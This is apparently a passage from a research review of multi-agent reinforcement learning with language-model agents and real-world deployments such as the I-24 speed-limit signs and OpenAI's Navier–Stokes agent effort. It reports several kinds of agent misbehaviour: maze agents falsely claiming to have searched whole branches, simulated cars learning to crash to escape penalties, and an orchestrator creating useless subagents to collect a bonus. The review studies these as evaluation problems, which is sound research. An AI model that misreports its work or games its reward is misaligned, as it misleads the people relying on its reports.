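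Unlike COMA or a difference reward, this avoids estimating each agent's contribution. An agent that did nothing useful in a successful team gets the same 1.73 as the others. Such errors should average out over many teams, but Jha and colleagues note that the signal for each agent gets noisier as the team grows, the dilution that Bagnell and Ng analysed.

Learning also starts slowly when success is rare. In the number-sharing task described below, about 3% of teams succeeded early in training. At that rate, about 22% of groups of eight teams contain a success. In the other groups, every team earns 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

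### Sharing numbers

In the first task, each agent receives a whole number from 1 to 99, and the team has to produce a sorted list of everyone's numbers. It succeeds if any agent submits the correct list. Sorting is easy, so the hard part is getting all the numbers to at least one agent.

Jha and colleagues trained teams of four for 200 updates and tested them on 32 new problems, six times each. They compared the team reward with two alternatives that used the same number of training episodes. In one, the model learned to imitate everything that successful teams wrote. In the other, each agent earned a reward only if its own list was correct.

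| Training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 1.6% | 93.2% |
| Imitation of successful teams | 1.6% | 34.9% |
| Individual rewards | 1.6% | 12.5% |

Imitation trains agents to copy whatever successful teams did, including sending redundant messages, and does not use the failed attempts. It therefore gives no direct signal about which habits distinguish success from failure.

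The same models then ran in larger teams without further training. With eight agents, the team-reward model succeeded about 55% of the time and the imitation model about 2%. With twelve, the team-reward model's success rate fell to about 18%, and with sixteen all the methods did poorly.

### Why more agents make the exchange harder

Suppose each number reaches a given teammate with probability $q$. This includes sending the number, reading it and recording it correctly. If the transfers are independent, one collector ends up with all $N$ numbers with probability $q^{N-1}$. Any of the $N$ agents can be the collector, so the team's chance of success is at most

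$$\min(1,\ Nq^{N-1}).$$

With $q = 0.9$, a particular collector hears from everyone with probability 0.73 in a team of 4, 0.21 in a team of 16 and 0.001 in a team of 64. The bound for the team is much looser. It is 0.08 for the largest team and 1 for the two smaller ones, where it is uninformative.

A team's actual chance of success depends on whether its members miss the same numbers. If each transfer fails independently, one agent may get a complete set even when the others don't. But if an agent never sends its number, all its teammates miss it. The team can still succeed if only one agent is silent, because that agent knows its own number and can collect the rest. If two are silent, each lacks the other's number, so no agent can get a complete set.

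| Agents | One particular collector | Team, separate failures | Team, failures to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| 64 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Agents in large teams therefore need very reliable habits. For a particular collector to succeed 90% of the time, $q$ must be 0.993 with 16 agents and 0.998 with 64.

As teams grew, the trained agents' success rate fell faster than a fixed $q$ would predict. If the team relied on one collector, 93% success with four agents would imply a $q$ of 0.977, and therefore 85% success with eight agents and 77% with twelve. The actual rates were 55% and 18%. The other two models in the table also overestimate success, so each transfer probably became less reliable as messages accumulated. The agents had also practised with only three teammates. Jha and colleagues point out that an agent needs a general rule, such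 as waiting until every teammate has reported, because it can't learn a separate response to each of the 32,768 possible combinations of senders in a team of 16.

### How one broadcast per agent emerged

Jha and colleagues logged the messages of about 51,000 teams trained with the team reward and sorted the teams by how they communicated. At first, about half the teams had at least one agent that never sent a message, and most of the rest exchanged direct messages. Partway through training, the agents switched to broadcasting messages to everyone, often repeatedly. By the end, each agent broadcast exactly once in about 80% of teams.

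To find out why, they compared teams that attempted the same problem with the same version of the model. In the first 100 updates, teams with one broadcast per agent succeeded 30 percentage points more often than teams that relied on direct messages. The team reward would therefore have reinforced this pattern while it was still rare. The comparison doesn't prove that the broadcasts caused the higher success rate, since teams that broadcast cleanly may have been more competent in other ways. Making some teams broadcast and leaving others alone would test that.

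Agents also acted sooner as training went on. Early in training, an agent typically wrote 700 to 880 words of reasoning before its first action. A teammate's message often arrived during that time, and the agent turned to its inbox. About 40% of the agents interrupted this way never sent their own number, compared with about 12% of the others. By the end of training, agents typically wrote 65 words before their first action and sent their number before any notification could interrupt them.

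The agents took part of this exchange from the prompt, which included an example broadcast with forty-two as the private number. When agents misstated their own number, they said forty-two a quarter of the time, and no other value made up more than 4% of the errors. But the model had the same example at the start of training, when it almost always failed.

The logs show that most teams that failed early in training never got all the numbers to one agent. Late in training, 71% of the failed teams had an agent that held every number but wrote a wrong one in its list, an error that more communication would do little to fix.

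### Why individual rewards led to silence

With individual rewards, sending a number helps only an agent's teammates. Late in training, agents that never sent a message submitted a correct list 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent at least one. However, teams with agents that never sent a message succeeded about 6 percentage points less often than other teams on the same problems. Training reinforced what worked for the individual agent, and more and more agents read their messages before sending any or never sent any. Economists call this a public goods problem, in which everyone would do better if all contributed, but each does better by letting the others contribute.

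In their written reasoning, the silent agents planned to send their number in 47% of their turns and mentioned rewards or credit in only 1%, which suggests they weren't plotting to take advantage of their teammates. A message interrupted many of them during a long first thought, and they never sent their own. Training with a team reward removed this habit because it hurt the team, but nothing discouraged it under individual rewards.

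### Searching a maze together

The second task is a maze in which one agent could succeed alone. It has 391 rooms, 27 of which are dead ends, and one of the dead ends is the exit. Each fork has three doors, listed in the same order for every agent. Each agent moves through its own copy of the maze, and the team succeeds when any agent reaches the exit. A complete search can take 780 moves, which is usually more than a single agent has.

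Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on scripted examples. In these, agents announced which branch they were entering and reported the branches they had finished. Agents trained to search alone learned from matching examples without messages. These are the results for four agents:

| Training | Success after examples | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward, with messages | 84.9% | 89.6% |
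| Individual rewards, with messages | 84.9% | 90.6% |
| Team reward, without messages | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Trained alone, best of four | 81.8% | 80.2% |

Removing messages lowered performance by 19 points, but most of that gap existed before reinforcement learning began, so it came mainly from the scripted examples. When Jha and colleagues left the examples out, the team of agents reached 13.5%, slightly below the 15.1% for four agents trained alone.

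Individual rewards worked here, which Jha and colleagues attribute to a lack of conflict between the agents, since any agent can reach the exit and its teammates' reports help it do so. That can't be the full explanation, because the episode ends when the first agent gets out. Only that agent is rewarded, so an agent that reports a dead end may help a competitor win. The agents probably kept reporting because the examples had taught them to, and training did little to change that.

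### Why best-of-N is the right comparison

A group of agents can do better than one agent even if its members ignore each other. If each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each agent independently solves a task with probability $p = 0.4$, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87% for four agents and 98% for eight. A high team score therefore shows coordination only if the team beats the same number of agents working alone, a comparison called *best-of-N*. The team should also have no advantage in training or in the amount of text it may write. Jha and colleagues gave the solo agents as many training runs as the team's members had in total, and the same token allowance per agent.

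The table shows how far the maze team was ahead of best-of-N at each size:

| Agents | Team's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | −8.3 |
| 2 | +4.7 |
| 4 | +9.4 |
| 6 | +7.3 |
| 8 | +0.5 |
| 12 | −1.6 |
| 16 | 0.0 |

A single agent from the team did worse than an agent trained alone. With four or six agents the team did better, and with eight or more, agents trained either way found the exit almost every time. Only the lead at six agents remained statistically significant after Jha and colleagues corrected for making two comparisons.

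In the best-of-four comparison, four agents trained alone scored 80%, ten points more than the team whose messages had been removed. The solo agents chose about evenly among the first three doors, whereas the team without messages favoured the first door on the list and did badly when the exit was behind the third. About half of the 19-point benefit of messages may therefore come from correcting a habit that the solo agents never had.

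The messages didn't spread the agents across the doors at the first fork particularly well either. All four agents announced a door before reading any announcements, and 40% of these first claims duplicated a teammate's, about the same share as if the four had chosen at random among the three doors. Only 14% of later claims duplicated a teammate's, and the agents overlapped in far fewer rooms than agents without messages did, so any useful division of the work probably came further into the maze.

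Best-of-N also works in practice only if someone can recognise the successful attempt, which is easy when an agent walks out of a maze. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Zou (2026) used a comparable but stricter test on mathematics and physics problems, counting a group of independent agents as correct if any member was. The groups scored 59.0%, and one strong agent with as much computation as a team scored 58.7%. Teams that had learned strategies for working together scored 66.7%. These teams must sometimes have found answers that none of their members found alone. Across eight benchmarks, teams gained most over their best member on problems where agents could recognise correct reasoning.

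Number sharing has no best-of-N comparison because an agent working alone can only guess the other numbers. Its success measure still has a related weakness. A team succeeds if any of its four lists is right, but a user would have to know which list to trust.

The experiments covered two tasks and very small models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Jha and colleagues also trained each condition only once. Their significance tests use six rounds of testing on the same trained model, so they can't show whether a second training run would produce the same gap. This matters little for a difference of 93% to 13%, but a lead of seven or nine points might disappear if the models were retrained.

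### A second run of number sharing

Ben Burtenshaw and Kashif Rasul describe another training run in *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a tutorial from Hugging Face, which hosts a large library of open models. They trained four agents on the number-sharing task with the same 0.6-billion-parameter model. Training took about five hours on two graphics processors and cost roughly $50.

According to oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese summary of the tutorial, the success rate during training rose from 6.6% to 82.3% in 75 updates, while the amount of text per team fell by 37%. The trained team solved 26 of 32 new problems. A separate run with Hugging Face's own training software reached 60.9% on new problems after 50 updates. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on one lucky run or one laboratory's code, though the final success rate may vary.

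The tutorial also compares trained teams with untrained ones, which solved 37.5% of problems when they had eight attempts at each. That is about what one would expect from eight independent attempts at the initial success rate. The eight attempts used about 103,000 tokens per problem and a trained team used about 8,000, so training saves a great deal of computation. But this comparison does not include single agents. 智东西, in *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), reports that later tutorials will compare teams and single agents on equal budgets, using tasks that one agent can solve.

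### Training only the leader

Large commercial systems can avoid much of the credit problem by training only one member of the team. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that acts as an *orchestrator*, which splits a task among subagents it creates. The model can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps, according to Kimi's announcement.

Training changes the orchestrator but leaves the subagents as they are. The Kimi Team chose this design because the correctness of the final answer doesn't show how well each subagent did. It also feared that training the orchestrator and subagents together would be unstable. With fixed subagents, training the orchestrator is an ordinary single-agent learning problem in which the subagents' reports are observations.

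The orchestrator still learned poor strategies from simple rewards. Sometimes it did all the work itself, which the Kimi Team calls *serial collapse*. A bonus for creating subagents counters this, but it also encourages the orchestrator to create subagents with nothing useful to do. A second bonus therefore rewards subtasks that the subagents finish. Both bonuses shrink to zero during training, so the reward eventually depends only on the quality of the result.

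The Kimi Team limits the time a task takes by counting *critical steps*:

$$\sum_t \Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big)$$

The number of critical steps at each stage $t$ is the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which need 4, 5 and 12 steps. The stage has 13 critical steps, although the agents take 22 steps in total. If the orchestrator can split the longest part into two parts of 6 steps, the count falls to 7. Adding subagents to the short parts wouldn't reduce the count.

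On a test that requires gathering many facts from the web, the team scored about 79%, compared with about 73% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times as fast. This supports the claim that the design is fast, but it doesn't compare the team with the best of N single-agent attempts. Critical steps leave out the work of every subagent except the slowest, so the team may have used much more computation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, calls Kimi K2.5 the most openly documented industrial case it found, but notes that Moonshot hasn't published enough to reproduce the training.

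An orchestrator makes a team easier to understand because its instructions show how it divided the work. In an s³ team, an observer has to reconstruct the division from everyone's messages.

### How much of the effort contributed

Process diagnostics such as forced idling depend on simple, countable actions. In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure wasted effort in a more complicated setting, an online role-playing game where 3 to 20 agents with different skills mine, craft, trade and fight. The agents can coordinate only by chat. The researchers tested existing language models on 100 tasks without training them, and none of the models were among the strongest available by late 2026.

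To compute the measure, a language model works backwards from the action that completed the task, judging at each earlier round which actions made an already identified contribution possible. If a lumberjack hands over logs and a woodworker turns them into a tool that the team needs, both actions count. The score is the share of all actions that contributed. In one example, 12 of 27 actions contributed, for a score of 44%.

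| Model | Tasks solved | Score, all tasks | Score, solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 0.320 | 0.609 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.0% | 0.294 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.0% | 0.206 | 0.571 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20.0% | 0.125 | about 0.63 |

Shu and colleagues conclude that less than a third of all actions contributed, even with the best model. However, they score every failed task as zero, whether the team wasted all its effort or did everything right until the last round. On the tasks that Gemini's agents solved, about 61% of their actions contributed, and the overall score is roughly this figure multiplied by the success rate. (The last entry for DeepSeek comes from the same relationship.) The low overall scores therefore mostly reflect how many tasks failed.

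The scores for solved tasks are more informative, but each model solved a different set of tasks, and the weaker models probably solved easier ones. The judgements seem fairly reliable, since a person agreed with the judging model on 69 of 84 actions. But neither the person nor the model reran a task without the action they were judging, so an action can count as a contribution even if a teammate would have done the same thing a moment later.

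Experiments that change what agents can say to each other provide better evidence of coordination. With Gemini, agents that couldn't communicate solved 22.9% of tasks, and a single agent with everyone's skills and items solved 28.6%. Letting one agent read every message and coordinate the rest raised success to 60.0%. Shu and colleagues compare these figures with the 52.0% for ordinary teams, but most of the percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 35, not 100. If they come from the 35-task subset used elsewhere in the study, they should be compared with the ordinary teams' 54.3% on that subset. By that comparison, teams with a coordinator solved only two more tasks than ordinary teams, but communication still more than doubled the success rate.

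### Do readable messages make a team understandable?

Messages make some problems easier to find. Shu and colleagues read the chats of Gemini's teams and found that 38% of the communication errors involved outdated or repeated information, such as asking for materials after a teammate had already finished the item. Anyone can spot such an error by reading the chat, whereas finding a comparable mistake in a StarCraft team would require studying its networks.

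In number sharing, though, a reader can tell little about whether the team works from a single message such as "My private number is forty-two," because teams that succeed and teams that fail both send it. The sender's own number appeared in 90% of late messages with the team reward and 64% with individual rewards. The important differences are which agents never write and whether agents send their number before reading. Jha and colleagues found these by counting messages and measuring when agents sent and read them.

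Messages can also be false. In the maze, agents that had visited every room of a branch never wrongly reported it as empty. But when an agent reported a branch as empty after seeing half of it or less, the branch contained the exit 13% of the time. In 65% of these false reports, the agent wrote that it had checked every door. Teams in which an agent had read a false report about the exit's branch succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for other teams. An observer who relied on the messages would have been misled too.

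An agent's private reasoning can leave out the cause of its behaviour. The silent agents' reasoning didn't reveal that individual rewards favoured silence, since they almost never mentioned rewards and often planned to send their number. The incentive affected them through training, which made some habits more common than others, so they didn't need to know about it. Reasoning may also become less informative as training goes on. In number sharing, the agents' first thoughts shrank to less than a tenth of their original length, perhaps partly because the reward penalises every token.

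People may also overestimate what they learn from reading, as did the experts who liked the written summaries of Diplomacy games. A better check is to change a message and see whether the other agents act differently. In the maze, a researcher could replay an episode up to the point where one agent reports an empty branch, change the name of the branch and let the others continue. The report guides their search if they now avoid the branch it names, but not if they go where they would have gone anyway, however sensible the conversation looks. Removing messages altogether, as Jha and colleagues did, shows that communication matters to the team, but not which messages matter or how the agents use them.

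## Teams at work outside the laboratory

Researchers can rerun a simulation with one car removed or one message changed, which is impossible with a real rush hour. Field tests lack this control but expose agents to real sensors, drivers and faults. However, many studies of industrial problems stop at simulation, and some of the agents deployed in the field never trained together.

### Speed limits on a Tennessee highway

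The best-documented field case is the control of 67 electronic speed limit signs along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. A learned policy began controlling the signs on 8 March 2024 and made about 35 million decisions in its first six months (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*).

The agents learned together, but there were only eight of them. Zhang and colleagues trained eight signs with MAPPO on a simulated seven-mile stretch, using one shared network, and then copied that network to all 67 real signs. Each agent observes the following:

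- the average speed of traffic at its own sensor and at the next sign's sensor upstream;
- how densely vehicles occupy the road at those two sensors;
- the limit that the next sign downstream has just chosen.

Every 30 seconds, the signs in each direction choose in turn a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph, starting with the sign farthest downstream. Each sign's agent has its own reward with three parts. The first penalises high limits in congested traffic, the second encourages neighbouring signs to slow drivers smoothly, and the third favours high limits when traffic allows them.

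Fixed rules constrain the policy. A mask removes any speed limit more than 10 mph above that of the next sign downstream. Three further checks keep the limits close to the actual speed of traffic, enforce lower local maximums, and remove a single high limit between two lower ones.

These rules make it hard to judge how well the agents coordinate. Once one sign shows 30 mph, the mask allows at most 40, 50 and 60 at the three signs before it, counting backwards, regardless of the network's output. So when drivers approaching a jam see limits of 60, 50, 40 and 30, the pattern may be due to the mask rather than to teamwork.

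Zhang and colleagues report that the policy set up to 98% of the limits without correction. This figure leaves out the signs with lower local maximums and includes quiet hours. During rush hour, the policy set 93% of limits westbound and 86.5% eastbound. These figures also count the mask's output as the policy's choice, so they don't show how often the mask overrode the network.

The engineers first ran the policy on live sensor data for more than two months without letting it control the signs. Each new version goes through about a month of such testing and then a checklist of required behaviours. The traffic centre's software also checks every limit before posting it.

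### What improved on the highway

Zhang and colleagues compared the policy with the rule-based program that had controlled the signs before. They used camera data from 15 weekday mornings to work out what drivers on a four-mile stretch would have encountered. When traffic ahead was slower than 30 mph, the learned policy posted a 30 mph limit in time in 88.6% of cases. The old program, which ran in parallel without controlling the signs, would have done so in 74.4%. False warnings were about equally rare with both.

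The camera data also revealed a measurement error. When the researchers scored the policy with the same roadside sensors that supply its observations, its success rate appeared to be 98.0%, but the real rate was 88.6%. Giving the policy the more detailed camera data as input raised the real rate to 94.0% without further training.

This is good evidence that the learned policy warns drivers better than the old program. It doesn't show that coordination was the reason, because the two programs differ in many ways. Zhang and colleagues have published the code and the data from one rush hour, so someone could replace the downstream sign's limit in each agent's observations with a fixed value, leave the mask unchanged, and count how many decisions change. That would show whether the network uses the downstream limit, but not how traffic would respond.

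The crash figures are much harder to interpret:

| Crashes per month | Year before the signs | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| While signs showed a reduced limit | 18.4 | 15.8 |
| At other times | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 |

For the year before, the researchers used old sensor data to work out when the signs would have shown a reduced limit. They report that the system cut the crash rate by 26%, which seems to be the 14% fall in the first row added to the 12% rise in the second. Taking the ratio of the two changes instead gives a cut of about 24%. The total number of crashes hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6%.

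The signs went into service in June 2023 under the rule-based program, and the learned policy controlled them for less than a third of the following year. The crash figures are therefore evidence about variable speed limits in general, and Zhang and colleagues call them preliminary.

### One hundred copies of one policy

An earlier test on the same highway used single-agent learning. In November 2022, a research consortium sent 100 cars into morning traffic to smooth out stop-and-go waves. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) describe training one simulated car with ordinary PPO and copying its policy to the whole fleet. The cars did not communicate with each other, but a central server sent each one a target speed based on traffic conditions along the road.

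The policy observes the car's own speed, the target speed, the current cruise control settings, the car's recent accelerations and whether another vehicle is within about 80 metres ahead. It then sets the cruising speed and the following gap. Its reward at each step is

$$r = 1 - c_1 a^2 - c_2(v-v_{\text{target}})^2 - \frac{c_3}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E_i - c_4 P,$$

where $a$ is the car's acceleration, $v$ its speed, and $E_i$ the fuel used by vehicle $i$. The sum covers the trained car and the simulated human drivers behind it. $P$ is 1 if the gap to the car in front is too small or too large, and 0 otherwise.

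The first version of the reward counted only the automated car's own fuel use and acceleration, and simulated cars learned to crash because a crash ended the penalties. The crashes stopped after the researchers added the fuel use of the 24 cars behind it to the reward and made the policy plan further ahead. The reward therefore encourages the automated car to help the drivers behind it, but training never included a second automated car.

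In a simulated traffic jam with 4% automated cars, fuel economy improved by 9.1%. Jang and colleagues have no comparable figure for the real road because they can't know how traffic would have moved without their cars, and conditions varied too much from day to day for a simple comparison. They compared vehicles at different distances behind the nearest automated car. Vehicles close behind one drove at steadier speeds and used less fuel on average.

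This is what one would expect if the cars smoothed the traffic, but there are other possible explanations. Vehicles close behind an automated car were also slower on average, and slower vehicles usually burn less fuel per second. Dense traffic also packs vehicles closer together, which shortens the distance to the nearest automated car. On the Monday of the test week, most of the fleet used its factory cruise control, so repeating the measurement with Monday's data would help separate the effect of the learned policy from that of dense traffic.

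The team checked the policy by comparing its outputs in the car's software with those of the original network and by making test drives. On most days of the test week, they also tried a newer version on five to ten cars before giving it to the fleet. The cars kept their factory safety systems, and another rule kept each car's speed setting near its recent average speed.

Even so, the server was offline for about ten minutes on Wednesday, and on Thursday it responded slowly or not at all. Every car relied on that server, so one fault could affect the whole fleet at once. Training a single car in a simulator would not have revealed this risk.

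### Live tests with a comparison group

Online companies can run two systems at the same time on different parts of their traffic, a comparison that the highway tests lacked. *MaRCA* (2025) applies multi-agent reinforcement learning to decide how much computation a recommender system uses for each request. In a four-week live test of five strategies, it significantly improved revenue and the other main measures. The company then extended it to all its traffic, hundreds of billions of requests a day.

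In February 2018, Alibaba tested agents that learned together in a live advertising market with 1,000 competing ads. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), each advertiser had its own Q-network, whose reward was that advertiser's purchases plus the total purchases of all advertisers. The survey explains that independent learners cancel out one another's gains in a shared auction, and that the common part of the reward restores those gains.

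These tests provide stronger evidence of an effect than a comparison of different days or years. But the Alibaba test compared the new system with the platform's usual bidding method, so it measured the effect of the whole system. To measure the effect of cooperation, a company would have to run the same agents with and without the common reward.

### Industrial problems in simulators

Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers*, studied teams of 12 to 24 simulated workers, including vehicles and people who pick items from shelves. The agents learned together. A manager agent assigns each worker a zone, the worker chooses a location in it, and a conventional route planner plots the way there. Each worker sees every other worker's location and destination, which is far more than the 3 × 3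 view in RWARE.

Pickers get a reward of 0.1 for each item they pick, vehicles get the same for receiving an item or delivering an order, and every worker loses 0.01 per time step. In the largest warehouse, the best learned team picked 1,371 order lines per hour, 11% more than the better of two standard industry methods. Independent learners without a manager picked 1,264, 3% more than the same method, so most of the gain came from having a manager. In the smallest warehouse, the independent learners did slightly better than the teams with a manager.

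The warehouse agents also follow a rule that no picker may choose a location another picker is already heading for, which prevents the kind of clash that Cardei and colleagues counted. Real people may not always go where the policy sends them.

Bouton, Farooq and colleagues (2021), in *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Mobile Networks*, trained more than 200 agents together for the telecoms company Ericsson, again in a simulator. Each agent controls one antenna and chooses among 16 tilt angles. It observes a four-number summary of its users' signal quality, and its part of the team's reward is the logarithm of their average download speed. The team's Q-value is a sum over pairs of antennas that can interfere with each other:

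$$Q(\mathbf{s},\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{(i,j)} Q_{ij}(s_i,s_j,a_i,a_j)$$

In each situation, a pair's term is a 16 × 16 table that an engineer can inspect to see which combinations of angles work well. Bouton and colleagues say that people can interpret these values. This claim is better supported than it would be for VDN, because training gives each pair its own target, so shifting value from one pair to another would worsen the fit. However, the method divides each antenna's reward equally among its neighbours, so a pair's value does not measure how strongly the two antennas affect each other.

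Recent research on traffic signals also relies on simulators. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025), nine junctions share one policy and a team reward, and each receives 79 numbers about nearby traffic and signals. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) simulates a 5 × 5 grid and part of Monaco. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning is still largely untested on the complex, coordinated timing plans that real signals follow.

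### Predicting Amazon's robots

Amazon has hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots, but a central coordinator assigns their tasks. *DeepFleet* (2025) describes networks that learned from records of these robots to predict their movements. The networks do not control the robots, though Amazon hopes to use them later to plan routes and avoid congestion.

One test asks how much time robots lose to one another:

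$$\frac{T_{\text{actual}}-T_{\text{free}}}{T_{\text{actual}}}$$

Here $T_{\text{free}}$ is how long the same trips would take if robots could pass through each other. Amazon tested its networks on seven warehouse floors over seven days, with predictions 60 seconds ahead. The best network was off by 3.4% on this measure of delay. Its input covers only the area around each robot, including the 30 nearest robots. A network about nine times as large, which processes the whole floor as an image, was off by 187%. The networks also differed in their training data, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that nearby agents matter most.

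An accurate forecast would help an operator prepare for a jam, but it would not explain why the jam forms. The forecasts may also become less accurate if Amazon changes how the coordinator assigns tasks, because the networks learned from robots that followed the existing system.

### Did designers avoid joint learning?

The two highway teams give mostly practical reasons for their choices, though designers might also prefer agents that learned alone because they are easier to analyse. Jang and colleagues used a simple one-lane simulator because a full simulation of the highway is slow and takes a lot of work to calibrate. The group did not reject joint learning in principle. An earlier study had trained automated cars together on a simulated California highway, and fuel use fell by 25% when these cars made up a tenth of the traffic. Zhang and colleagues chose eight agents by trial and error,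 balancing training results against computation.

The wish for understandable behaviour influenced the rules around the policy more than the policy itself. The Tennessee traffic centre required speed limits close to the actual speed of traffic so that staff could easily explain them to motorists. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may rule out less conventional ways of breaking up traffic waves. They suggest extracting a simpler version of the policy in future work to understand its logic. The signs therefore went into service before anyone had done this.

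Training one car makes that car easier to test, but the fleet is still not easy to understand because a hundred copies can affect one another through the traffic between them. The training simulator contained no such interactions.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The largest team with a published account worked on mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how language-model agents proved that the equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once.

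OpenAI started the effort on 1 September 2026 with several groups of agents working on different problems. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and communicate within their group. Some groups tried to prove that fluid motion under the Navier–Stokes equations always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, the Euler equations without an external force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution.

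OpenAI's staff also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. They later used the company's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on in new prompts. The successful group, which received such prompts, found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began. Another model then took 17 hours to write and check a formal version in Lean.

The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they probably did most of their writing alone. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

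OpenAI's account does not mention training the agents on a team reward, the method Jha and colleagues used in s³, or explain how agents within a group divided the work. The proof therefore shows what the whole system achieved with the help of the staff's decisions and an improved model that replaced the first one partway through, but not how much the messages helped.

A best-of-N comparison with the same model and prompts would suit this kind of task, because Lean can check whether a proof is correct. Repeating the full effort would cost millions of dollars, but starting with the Euler problem, which used 100 agents for 50 hours, would be much cheaper.
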